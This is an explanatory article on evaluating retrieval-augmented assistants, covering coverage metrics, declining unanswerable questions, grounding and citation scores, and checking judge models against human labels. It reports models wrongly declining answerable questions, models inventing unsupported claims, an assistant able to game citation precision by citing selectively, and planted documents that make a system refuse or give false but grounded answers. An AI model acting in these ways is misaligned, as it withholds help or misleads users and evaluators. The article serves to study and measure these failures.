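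Samuel and colleagues conclude that retrieval coverage is a reliable early sign of answer coverage. Their figures support this well for the pipeline that searches once, but much less well for the others. The averages come from only 15 set-ups, so a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance. On individual requests, though, coverage was a better guide than relevance for every pipeline.

The other text task had 55 shorter questions, many of which a single document could answer. Relevance predicted the set-up averages in this task about as well as alpha-nDCG did, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.91 for relevance and 0.40 to 0.87 for alpha-nDCG. One of the pipelines included in these correlations covered 26% of the nuggets with one retriever and 51% to 62% with the other 14, and an outlier like that can shift a correlation considerably. The Llama model that wrote the answers in this task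 also labelled which documents contained each nugget, so the two measurements were not fully independent.

The link between retrieval scores and report coverage is weaker for an iterative pipeline such as LangGraph. The retriever is scored on the documents it returns for the original request, which the generator may never use. LangGraph writes its own queries, reviews what it has found, and searches again for what is missing. It can also adapt its wording to a weak search method, such as by using exact terms with a keyword retriever. Its reports covered 55.9% of the nuggets with reranked keyword search, which had an alpha-nDCG of 0.583, but 53.2% with a retriever that scored 0.691.

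Searching repeatedly did not make the reports more complete overall. LangGraph covered 49% to 57% of the nuggets across the 15 set-ups, and Bullet List covered 57% to 64%. For an iterative system, it makes more sense to measure coverage over everything the system collected, or in the answer itself.

In the video task, answer coverage tended to be slightly lower when retrieval was better, with a correlation of -0.58 between coverage and alpha-nDCG. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model's training data already covered the events, which were prominent news between 2015 and 2023, and that the model drew on that data for its answers. Coverage also varied little, from 86.6% to 90.9%, so small differences could determine the correlation. A company's leave rules are not in a model's training data, so the text results are the better guide for the leave assistant.

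### Questions that the retrieved text cannot answer

A retriever cannot find a fact that the collection lacks. Nearly half of the Warsaw students' questions had no page that answered them, and a good system should decline such questions instead of guessing.

Developers first need to know whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if the information in it allows a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

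The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. If the retriever returns only the old leave policy, the context is sufficient for the answer "ten days, by 30 June". If it returns both policies with nothing to show which one applies, the context is insufficient because they contradict each other. A sufficiency test can therefore detect gaps and conflicts, but not an outdated page retrieved without the current one.

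Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult cases and compared several automatic raters with those labels. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with the labels in 93% of cases. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) is instructed to decide from the context alone, even if it could answer the question without it. It also lists what is missing. If the deadline were missing, the developer could use such a list to search the collection for it and find out whether the retriever missed it or the documents didn't contain it.

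Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often once they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that fall is an improvement, because retrieval made many of the questions answerable. But the models, all from 2024, often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient. They also answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes from memory and sometimes by guessing correctly between two options. Counting only wrong answers would therefore miss many cases in which a model answered without enough evidence.

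Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, separated the two kinds of question from the start. They gave models wiki pages about the game Minecraft as those pages stood on 31 March 2025. Of their questions, 700 had answers in the pages, and 300 were about features that the wiki documented only later. Averaged over 27 models, some of which they ran both with and without extended reasoning, the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined was:

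- 17.1% without retrieval
- 56.4% with one search
- 46.4% when the model could ask for up to two more searches

The extra searches raised accuracy on the answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, a model declined to answer a question about an unfamiliar creature after the first search, then searched again and answered from a passage about a different creature. Neither larger nor newer models declined more reliably.

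Thakur and colleagues also counted a failure that a simple test could mistake for caution. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, one model replied that no such item exists, so it would give zero points. The item existed, but the wiki described it only after the cut-off date. A leave assistant would make the same mistake if it found no page about a sabbatical scheme and told an employee that the company has none, instead of saying only that the documents don't cover the question.

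### Building the test cases

Removing the passages that contain a question's answer can make an unanswerable test case. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, did this with 54 questions about invented companies and people, so that models could not answer from memory. They also kept the original versions, so they could count how often a model declined to answer when the evidence was missing and how often it declined when the evidence was present. The table shows some of the English results.

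| Model | Correct responses to the unanswerable cases | Answerable questions wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 22.2% |

The first column also includes a few cases with contradictory or cut-off passages. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the table shows why a test needs both rates. Claude Sonnet 4 has the best result in the first column, but it declined more than a third of the questions it could have answered. Training a model to decline can have the same effect. In the Minecraft test, a small model trained to do so correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. An attack can also cause a rise in wrongly declined questions after release, since some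 planted documents are written to make a system refuse.

Unanswerable test cases can be too easy to detect. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) tried to tell sufficient from insufficient cases just by counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage. When the insufficient cases paired a passage with an unrelated question, this method ranked the sufficient case first 99.3% of the time. When people had written unanswerable questions specifically about the passage, it did so only 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the leave assistant, a page about sick leave that has its own deadline is a better replacement for the deadline passage than a page about parking.

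Chen and colleagues tested 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters on harder cases like these, instructing them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of those cases. Phi-4, the best at declining, also declined 18.3% of the cases with enough evidence.

Passages that are wrong, or correct but too general, also cause difficulty. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave models each question with four different sets of five passages. The first set had only passages associated with the question, the second replaced two of them with similar passages that lacked the answer, and the third had only such passages. The fourth included a passage in which a plausible but false answer replaced the true one. According to *CLADE* (2026), an instruction to decline works when the evidence is missing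 but fails when it is misleading or accurate but too general. "Unused leave carries over within limits" would be an example of a passage that is accurate but too general.

Setiawan counts declining to answer as the only correct response to the false passage, but the same passage would be sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. A model could reject the passage only if it had correct information from elsewhere, which it seldom has for a company's internal rules. Tests of whether a model declines to answer should therefore use missing or incomplete evidence, and developers need to test separately for outdated and planted documents.

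### Questions with only part of an answer

Most of these tests score the answer as a whole, but real questions often have several parts. If the retriever finds the five-day rule but misses the deadline, the assistant should give the number of days and say that it could not find the deadline. Declining to answer would withhold useful information. Vital Strict does not distinguish the honest partial answer from one that invents a deadline, because both score 0.50.

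In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a small pilot with 30 cases about visas, university admissions and software. Each question had three parts, which were scored separately, and the reference text covered one, two or all of them. When the prompt only supplied the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Mohammadi then added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the text and to say which parts it did not cover. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, but Llama also began to withhold 7% of the parts it could have answered.

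This is a far better result than Chen and colleagues obtained with a similar instruction. The test cases probably explain much of the difference, since Mohammadi's texts left out whole parts of the question, while many of Chen's came close to containing the answer. A developer should try the instruction, which is easy to add, and then test it on passages from the company's own documents that almost contain the answer.

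The errors that remained in Mohammadi's pilot were mostly overstatements. For example, a text said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, but the answer said that the required score is 6.5. The measured rate depended on the judge model. One model flagged overstatements in 2% of the covered parts of Claude Haiku's answers, and a stronger one flagged them in 17%.

Correct refusals can also lower a system's grounding score. Mohammadi ran the Ragas faithfulness score, which measures the share of an answer's statements that the context supports, on 20 answers he had checked by hand. Every answer scored below the maximum of 1, including the five he had judged free of unsupported claims. "I don't have that information" is scored as an unsupported statement, so developers should count correct refusals separately before averaging the scores.

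## Measuring whether the documents support the answer

Coverage scores do not penalize false additions, so testers also need a grounding test, which checks whether the retrieved passages support the answer. Grounding is also called faithfulness, groundedness, adherence or support.

### Counting supported claims

To compute the usual grounding score, a language model splits the answer into claims, each stating a single fact. A checker then decides whether the retrieved passages support each claim. The score is the share of claims that pass:

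$$\text{Grounding}=\frac{\text{number of claims that the passages support}}{\text{number of claims in the answer}}$$

Suppose the retriever has found the current leave policy and the assistant answers: "You can carry over up to five unused days into next year. You must use them by 31 March, unless your manager grants an extension. This rule has applied since the start of 2026."

| Claim | Does the policy support it? |
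|---|---|
| Unused leave can carry over into the next year | Yes |
| The limit is five days | Yes |
| Staff must use the days by 31 March | Yes |
| A manager can grant an extension | No |
| The rule has applied since the start of 2026 | Yes |

The policy supports four of the five claims, so the score is 0.80. A different way of splitting the same answer gives a different score:

| Unit of scoring | Supported | Score |
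|---|---|---|
| Five single-fact claims | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Four claims, with the first two merged | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Three sentences, each passing or failing | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Three sentences, with half credit for partial support | 2.5 of 3 | 0.83 |
| The whole answer, passing or failing | 0 of 1 | 0.00 |

The answer contains the same single error in every row. A developer comparing two versions of the assistant therefore has to split both sets of answers with the same model and instructions.

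Splitting can also hide an error. Suppose the policy covers only full-time staff and the answer says that all staff can carry over five days. If the model shortens this to "five days carry over", it removes the false part, "all staff", before the check.

Because the score is the share of claims that are supported, a longer answer can also score higher while containing the same error. If the assistant added five correct statements from the policy, the score would rise from 0.80 to 0.90, but the employee would still read that her manager can extend the deadline. It is therefore useful to report the number of unsupported claims per answer as well.

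### Judge models, entailment models and citation checks

The most flexible checker is a judge model, a general language model given the passages, a claim and instructions for deciding whether the passages support the claim. It can combine facts from several passages and explain its decision, but the score depends on the choice of judge. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) scored several designs of a retrieval-augmented system with GPT-5.1 and then with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores changed, but the designs kept the same ranking.

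The second kind of checker is an entailment model. Developers train it on pairs of texts labelled by whether the first supports the second, and it does only this task. Entailment models are usually much smaller than judge models, so they cost less to run on thousands of claims. Since 2023, Vectara has used a detection model called HHEM for a public leaderboard of how often language models add unsupported information to summaries.

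Vectara has since adopted a judge model as well, because existing detection methods had weaknesses. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents FaithJudge, which gives a language model examples of unsupported statements that people have labelled. The newer leaderboard also covers question answering and text written from data tables. FaithJudge combines the flexibility of a judge model with human guidance, but somebody has to supply the labelled examples.

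The third method checks citations sentence by sentence, as in the support layer of TREC 2025. Upadhyay and colleagues score full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. One sentence said that events such as Jackie Robinson breaking racial barriers still resonate, but that inequality remains a critical concern. The cited passage, which mentioned Robinson's entry into baseball, supported only part of that sentence.

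The grades feed two scores. Citation precision measures how well the citations support the sentences they belong to. Citation recall measures how much of the answer has support from its citations. If $s_i$ is the grade for sentence $i$, and a sentence without a citation gets 0, then:

$$\text{Citation precision}=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\text{number of sentences with a citation}} \qquad \text{Citation recall}=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\text{number of sentences}}$$

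These formulas assume one checked citation per sentence, as at TREC, where assessors checked only the first citation listed. Suppose the first two sentences of the leave answer cite the current policy and the third has no citation. The first sentence gets 1, and the second gets 0.5 because the policy gives the deadline but doesn't mention an extension. Citation precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and citation recall is 1.5/3, or 0.50.

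If the assistant dropped the citation from the second sentence, precision would rise to 1.00 and recall would fall to 0.33. An assistant scored on precision alone could therefore raise its score by citing sources only for the sentences where the citation is most likely to be correct.

A citation check and a claim check can give different results for the same sentence. The statement that the rule took effect at the start of 2026 passes the claim check because the policy supports it, but lowers citation recall because it has no link. A sentence that cites the sick-leave page for a fact in the leave policy would also pass a claim check against all the passages, but a citation check would catch the wrong link. An assistant that shows its sources to staff needs both checks.

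### Ragas faithfulness and answer relevance

Two widely used scores from the Ragas toolkit measure different properties of an answer. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas. One of them, faithfulness, is the claim-based grounding score defined above.

Answer relevance measures whether the answer addresses the question. A language model reads the answer and writes $N$ questions that it might be answering, usually three. An embedding model, written $E$, turns these questions and the original question $q$ into vectors, and the score is their average similarity:

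$$\text{Answer relevance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{sim}\big(E(q),E(\tilde q_i)\big)$$

Here $\tilde q_i$ is the $i$-th question a model writes from the answer. A model given the answer "five days carry over, and you must use them by 31 March" would probably write something close to the employee's question. If the answer were instead a correct statement about doctor's notes, the model would write questions about sick leave, and the similarity would be lower.

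Answer relevance does not depend on the retrieved passages. "Ten days, by 30 June" would lead to much the same questions as the correct answer, and so get much the same score, whether or not any document supported it. The statement about doctor's notes could get a perfect faithfulness score if the retriever had returned the sick-leave page.

Ros and colleagues compared five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 200 Khmer questions about telecoms documents, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest faithfulness, at 0.859, and the lowest answer relevance, at 0.779. Llama-SEA-LION had the lowest faithfulness, at 0.556, and the second-highest answer relevance, at 0.831. But SeaLLMs did well on both, with 0.846 for faithfulness and 0.867 for relevance. All the relevance scores fall within a narrow range, and Ros and colleagues advise using them only to compare systems, because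 the scores are similarities between vectors and have no clear meaning by themselves.

They also compared the answers with experts' reference answers. Qwen3.5-9B, the most faithful model, scored only 0.303 on this measure of factual correctness, and the best model scored 0.380. The retriever probably explains much of the difference between faithfulness and correctness. It put the expected passage among the three that the generator received for only 28.5% of the questions, so a generator could often stay close to its passages and still lack the right facts.

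### Separating generator faults from retriever faults

A developer can find out which part is at fault by running each question twice. In the first run, which researchers call the oracle condition, the generator receives text from the correct documents. In the second, it receives whatever the retriever finds. If the leave assistant invents an extension even when given the current policy, the generator is at fault. If it answers correctly in the first run but gives ten days in the second, the developer should check the retriever.

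*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Canadian case law. A language model wrote its 532 questions in the style of laypeople and lawyers, and the reference answers came from law students and a paralegal. Gemini 2.5 Pro split each system's answer into claims and checked each claim against both the supplied documents and the reference answer. Grounding is the share of claims that the documents support, and accuracy is the share that the reference answer supports.

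| Generator | Grounding, correct documents | Grounding, retrieved documents | Accuracy, correct documents | Accuracy, retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.581 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.798 | 0.745 | 0.628 | 0.491 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.749 | 0.710 | 0.579 | 0.420 |

Even with the correct documents, 20% to 25% of the claims had no support, which suggests the generators were at fault. Switching to the retrieved documents lowered grounding by only 0.02 to 0.05 but lowered accuracy by 0.14 to 0.16. With the retrieved documents, the generators followed their sources about as closely but departed from the experts' answers more often. A developer who looked only at grounding would conclude that retrieval hardly mattered.

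Retriever errors explain only part of the fall in accuracy. Many court decisions can support a sound answer to the same legal question, and when experts reviewed a sample of the retrieved documents, they found relevant ones that were missing from the reference list. An answer based on a different but suitable case may therefore score lower on accuracy without being wrong. Long answers also score lower when they add correct details that the expert left out.

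Even in the run with correct documents, the software selected passages from those documents, so the generator may have missed a fact because the selected passages omitted it. For a short document like the leave policy, a developer can avoid this by supplying the whole text.

Zhao and colleagues also examined two samples of 25 unsupported claims by hand. In the sample from Gemma with the correct documents, about 42% were valid background or concluding statements that the documents did not contain. The other 58% were real errors, such as misapplying legal tests, attributing facts to the wrong document, and confusing "shall not" with "may not". In the sample from Gemini with retrieved documents, about 60% were legitimate summaries of several passages, worded too differently from the original for the judge to match, and about 40% were inventions. From these samples, Zhao and colleagues estimate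 that between 8% and 29% of all claims were hallucinations. They reached the upper figure by counting every unsupported claim in the worst set of results as a hallucination, and the lower one by applying the 40% share to the best set, where about 20% of the claims were unsupported. Because this range is so wide, developers should read some of the failed claims before attributing them all to the generator.

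Their results also show that similar percentages of unsupported claims can mean very different numbers of them. With retrieved documents, 29% of Qwen's claims were unsupported, compared with 26% of Gemma's. But Qwen's answers averaged 14,685 characters and Gemma's 6,057, so the average Qwen answer probably contained well over twice as many unsupported claims.

TREC 2025 included a task that isolates the generator in another way. All teams received the same ranked passages and wrote answers of up to 400 words from them, so differences in the scores came from how they used the passages. A company choosing between two generators can do the same by saving one set of retrieved passages and giving it to both.

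A better retriever doesn't guarantee better grounding. Levy and colleagues tested 167 combinations of components, such as different ways to split documents or rerank results. They found that the changes that most improved retrieval were not the ones that most improved faithfulness, and some improved one but harmed the other. Adding a loop for the system to check and revise its own work made almost no difference to the faithfulness of an already strong design, but it slowed responses and lowered the retrieval score. Each combination answered only 56 questions in the faithfulness test, and GPT-5.1 both wrote and judged the answers, so the small differences between designs are uncertain. Still, the results are a reason to repeat the grounding test after any change to the retriever.

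### How current models score on FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark maintained by Google researchers, measures whether a model's answers are supported by the document it is given. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's second version, released in December 2025. Each model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a question or a summary task, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The benchmark doesn't include a retriever, so it can help a company choose a generator but can't replace a test of the whole system.

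Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each answer as a whole, and a single unsupported claim makes it fail. Statements that need no source do not count against it. The judges also fail answers that are too vague to be useful, because a model could otherwise score well by saying very little. For example, when a user asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, the reply was that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The document supports that reply, but the reply leaves out nearly everything the user wanted. The final score averages the two judges' pass rates.

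| Model | FACTS Grounding score, December 2025 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | ±2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | ±2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | ±2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | ±3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | ±2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | ±2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% | ±2.2 |

Some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. A company therefore can't assume that upgrading its generator will improve grounding.

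The four highest scores went to models from Google and OpenAI, which also made the judge models. Language models tend to favor their own output, so Cheng and colleagues used two judges to reduce this bias. GPT-5.1 and o3 scored low even though they share a developer with one of the judges. Small gaps between companies still deserve caution, especially as neither judge always agrees with human raters.

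According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the data science platform Kaggle runs the benchmark's tests and keeps some of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 led the grounding board with 76.17% as of late March 2026, but the benchmark continues to add models, and later ones may score higher. The second version of the benchmark has the same questions as the first but uses different judges and revised judging instructions, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Vectara has also replaced its test set with a larger and harder one, designed to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

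A score of 74% on FACTS Grounding and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.766 for legal answers measure different things. FACTS Grounding counts answers in which every claim is supported, while Zhao and colleagues counted individual supported claims. If every claim had the same independent chance $p$ of being supported, an answer with $n$ claims would pass the FACTS rule with probability $p^n$. With 15 claims per answer, a model would need support for about 98% of its claims to score 74%, since $0.98^{15}\approx 0.74$. This is only a rough guide because real errors tend to cluster in difficult answers, but it shows how much harder the whole-answer rule is.

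### Fully grounded answers can be false

Grounding measures agreement with the documents, and the documents may be wrong. Suppose somebody plants a page in the company's collection falsely saying that 20 days of leave carry over. The retriever returns it, and the assistant tells an employee that she can carry over 20 days. The passage supports the answer's only claim, so its grounding score is 1.0. That score is correct under the definition of grounding, so a more accurate judge would give the same one.

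Retrieving the current policy as well may not lower the score. Zhao and colleagues count a claim as supported if at least one passage supports it, even if another contradicts it. If the generator receives both the planted page and the current policy, "five days" and "20 days" each score 1.0.

| Retrieved passages | Assistant's answer | Grounding | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Five days carry over | 1.0 | Yes |
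| Replaced policy | Ten days carry over | 1.0 | No |
| Planted page | 20 days carry over | 1.0 | No |
| Current policy and planted page | 20 days carry over | 1.0 | No |
| Planted page | Five days carry over | 0.0 | Yes |

In the last row, the assistant scores lower for giving the right answer. This is unlikely with a company's internal rules, which the model seldom knows from training, but it can happen with public facts. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the outdated document would not have supported a model's correct medical answer, but a model that switched to the old position would have looked fully grounded.

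Genuine documents can also lead to answers that are well grounded but inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues note that their score measures support from the supplied evidence "rather than independent legal correctness". In their tests with retrieved documents, Gemini's answers for the group of smaller provinces and territories had the highest grounding, 0.822, but the lowest accuracy, 0.401. For Ontario, grounding was 0.724 and accuracy was 0.447.

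To detect a false but grounded answer, testers need a standard that does not come from the retrieved passages. In a separate benchmark of questions about images, Cheng and colleagues use a list of facts that people wrote for each question. An answer passes only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One question asked what a pictured locomotive was and when it was introduced. A model named the locomotive correctly but failed because its dates, 1939 and 1945, conflicted with the 1949 on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%, but did both in 46.9%.

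For the leave assistant, the personnel department can list the correct number of days and the deadline for each test question. Testers then compare the answers with that list, which stays the same when somebody adds a false page to the collection. Tests with poisoned documents rely on the same kind of comparison, because a fully successful attack can leave the grounding score at 1.0.

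## Checking the automated judge

Many coverage and grounding scores depend on a language model acting as a judge. If the judge makes mistakes, some scores will be wrong, and developers can't tell this from the scores alone. They can find out how far to trust a judge by comparing its judgments with human labels on a set of cases, called a golden set. Judges that decide whether an attack succeeded need the same check.

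### Comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels

Suppose the personnel department reads 100 answers from the leave assistant and marks each one as grounded or ungrounded. The judge then scores the same answers from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.8 counts as a pass.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say grounded | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| People say ungrounded | 15 | 15 | 30 |
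| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and the people reach the same verdict. Here it is 80%, but a judge that passed every answer would reach 70%, because 70 of the answers are grounded. The judge in the table also misses half of the ungrounded answers, which are the ones the developer most needs to find.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If the judge had handed out its 80 passes and 20 fails at random, it would have agreed with the people on about 62% of the answers (0.70 × 0.80 for the grounded ones plus 0.30 × 0.20 for the others). Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance level $p_e$:

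$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.62}{1-0.62}=0.47$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets 0.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the correlation between the two sets of yes-or-no labels. It is high only when the judge does well on both grounded and ungrounded answers, even if one kind is much rarer. With $a$ and $b$ for the counts in the table's first row and $c$ and $d$ for those in the second:

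$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}=\frac{65\times15-5\times15}{\sqrt{70\times30\times80\times20}}=0.49$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the judge's scores instead of its verdicts. If a developer picks one grounded and one ungrounded answer at random, AUROC is the probability that the judge gives the grounded one the higher score, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. AUROC doesn't depend on the pass mark, so it can be high even when the pass mark is badly chosen. A judge that gave every grounded answer 0.95 and every ungrounded answer 0.85 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but with a pass mark of 0.8 it would pass every ungrounded answer.

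The judge's mistakes also make real improvements look smaller. In the example, 70% of the answers are grounded but the judge passes 80%. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises the grounded share to 85% and the judge makes mistakes at the same rates as before. The judge would then pass 86%, so a gain of 15 points would look like a gain of 6.

### The RAGBench test of two judges

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) tested two judges on RAGBench, a public collection of 100,000 questions with documents, answers and labels showing whether the documents support each answer. Both judges scored the same 1,200 answers, 100 from each of RAGBench's 12 datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers where possible.

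The cheaper judge, gpt-4.1-nano, had an AUROC of only 0.603 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.634). Every reply followed the required format and included a plausible explanation, so a developer reading its output would have had no sign that its judgments were unreliable. No pass mark from 0.1 to 0.9 gave an MCC above 0.17. The stronger judge, GPT-4o, had an AUROC of 0.783, but its results varied widely between datasets.

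| Dataset | GPT-4o's AUROC | MCC at a pass mark of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal contracts (CUAD) | 0.620 | 0.199 |
| Electronics manuals (EManual) | 0.630 | 0.040 |
| Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 0.665 | 0.311 |
| Car manual (DelucionQA) | 0.800 | 0.166 |
| Web searches (MS MARCO) | 0.859 | 0.618 |
| Experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 0.883 | 0.572 |

With 100 answers per dataset, each AUROC could easily be off by about 0.1, but the gap between legal contracts and experts' questions is too large to be due to chance alone. The car manual shows why a developer needs both columns. GPT-4o usually scored supported answers higher than the rest, but a pass mark of 0.8 separated the two groups poorly, so a different pass mark might work much better. On the electronics manuals, the ranking itself was also weak, which no change of pass mark could fix.

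Both judges are older models, and a current one may do better. The RAGBench labels also come from language models. The benchmark's makers calibrated those models against human labels, but some of the judges' apparent errors may still be errors in the labels. Zeloni and colleagues work for Protom Group, the consulting firm that runs AGO, a release gate whose users must validate the judge for every client. Their conclusion that each client needs its own test suits that business, although the benchmark is public and others can repeat the comparison.

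In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025) also assume that a judge's reliability depends on the text. They trained small models to predict which of ten judges would agree with human experts on a given case, using features such as length, readability and topic. A weighted average of scores from the judges most likely to agree followed human ratings more closely than any single judge or fixed panel did. The method still needs a golden set, because the small models learn from human labels.

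Agreement among several judges does not by itself show that they are reliable. In *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), three judges from different developers scored five models' answers to Reddit questions. The judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of at least 0.85, but their scores barely separated the five models. Half of the cases paired a question with an answer to a different question. Such mismatches are easy to mark down, which probably explains much of the agreement.

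### Building a golden set

Zeloni and colleagues require a new golden set for each field in which a company uses the judge. People give every case a yes-or-no label for each quality that the judge scores, such as grounding. A set of 30 cases is enough for a first check, but the set must contain at least 100 before the judge's scores can count towards a release. For each quality, the rarer label must make up at least 30% of the cases, and some cases must be borderline.

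Two people label the cases independently and then settle their differences. Their initial rate of agreement sets a ceiling on the agreement to expect from the judge. If two members of the personnel department agree on only 85% of the answers about leave, a judge that agrees with them on 83% is doing about as well as anyone could expect.

The 30% rule matters because the number of rarer cases limits how precisely a developer can measure the judge's misses. In the leave example, the judge caught 15 of the 30 ungrounded answers. With so few cases, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%. A test set of only 30 answers in total might contain just nine ungrounded ones, too few for a useful estimate. Zeloni and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval for every measure. In an early trial with 300 answers, the cheaper judge's AUROC was 0.563, with an interval of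 0.495 to 0.631, so they could not yet rule out that it did no better than chance.

The results of checking a judge apply only to the exact model, instructions and pass mark that the developer tested. Zeloni and colleagues repeat the test after any change to these, and they warn that companies hosting a model may update it without notice. TREC's nugget scores illustrate the risk. In 2024, GPT-4o matched nuggets to answers more strictly than the human assessors did. In 2025, GPT-4.1 did the matching less strictly than people did. Upadhyay and colleagues found that all 20 runs that people also checked by hand scored higher with GPT-4.1. The run that people ranked first scored 0.39 by hand and 0.48 with GPT-4.1. The questions also changed between the two years, so the new model may not be the only cause, but a correction based on the 2024 results would have made the 2025 scores less accurate.

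Developers also need to check the software around the judge. Before their final run, Zeloni and colleagues found a bug that silently limited how many documents reached the judge. A judge that never receives the passage with the 31 March deadline will fail a correct answer, and the developer may blame the generator.

### Altering correct answers in known ways

A good assistant gives few ungrounded answers, which makes them hard to collect. If 5% of the leave answers are ungrounded, somebody has to read about 600 to find 30. A quicker method is to insert errors into correct answers.

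*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 100 questions that people had typed into Google. A language model paraphrased each correct answer and then wrote four more versions with a growing number of false facts. In an answer about American independence, the first altered version moved the declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776. In the fourth, the year was 1781 and the colonies had broken away from Spain. The researchers knew the correct order of the five versions, so they could check whether a judge's scores fell as the errors increased.

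Kendall's tau measures this and would be -1 if the scores always fell. Six open-weight models that scored each answer directly reached between -0.70 and -0.86. A Ragas score that splits the answer into claims and compares them with a reference answer reached -0.95. A cheaper version, in which a language model splits the answer and an entailment model compares the claims, reached -0.94 or -0.96, depending on the language model. Llama 3.3 70B improved from -0.86 when it scored answers directly to -0.94 when it only split them. This suggests that checking individual claims helps, regardless of the model used.

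The experiments date from 2025 and don't include the newest judges. They also test whether an answer is correct against a reference answer, not whether the retrieved passages support it. Some alterations were poor. A few left the main fact intact, and others made an answer contradict itself. Two reviewers compared the machine's alterations with a human expert's for 20 questions and mostly found no clear difference in quality, although they often disagreed with each other.

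For a grounding test, the developer could change "five days" to "six days" in a correct answer and leave the policy passage unchanged. The judge should then fail the answer. Real errors may be harder to detect than planted ones, since an invented rule about a manager's extension sounds plausible and contradicts nothing in the policy. Altered answers work best alongside real errors that people have found. Gharsallah and colleagues also did not test harmless changes, such as adding a sentence with no content, which can raise the scores of some entailment models.

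### The TREC 2024 support study

Human labels contain errors too, so the judge is not always wrong when it disagrees with them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on nearly 11,000 sentences from 45 submissions answering 36 questions. Both labelled each sentence as having full, partial or no support from the first passage it cited. The assessors labelled the sentences for 22 questions from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

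| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label from both | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa, worked out from the label counts | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support" according to the assessors | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" according to GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

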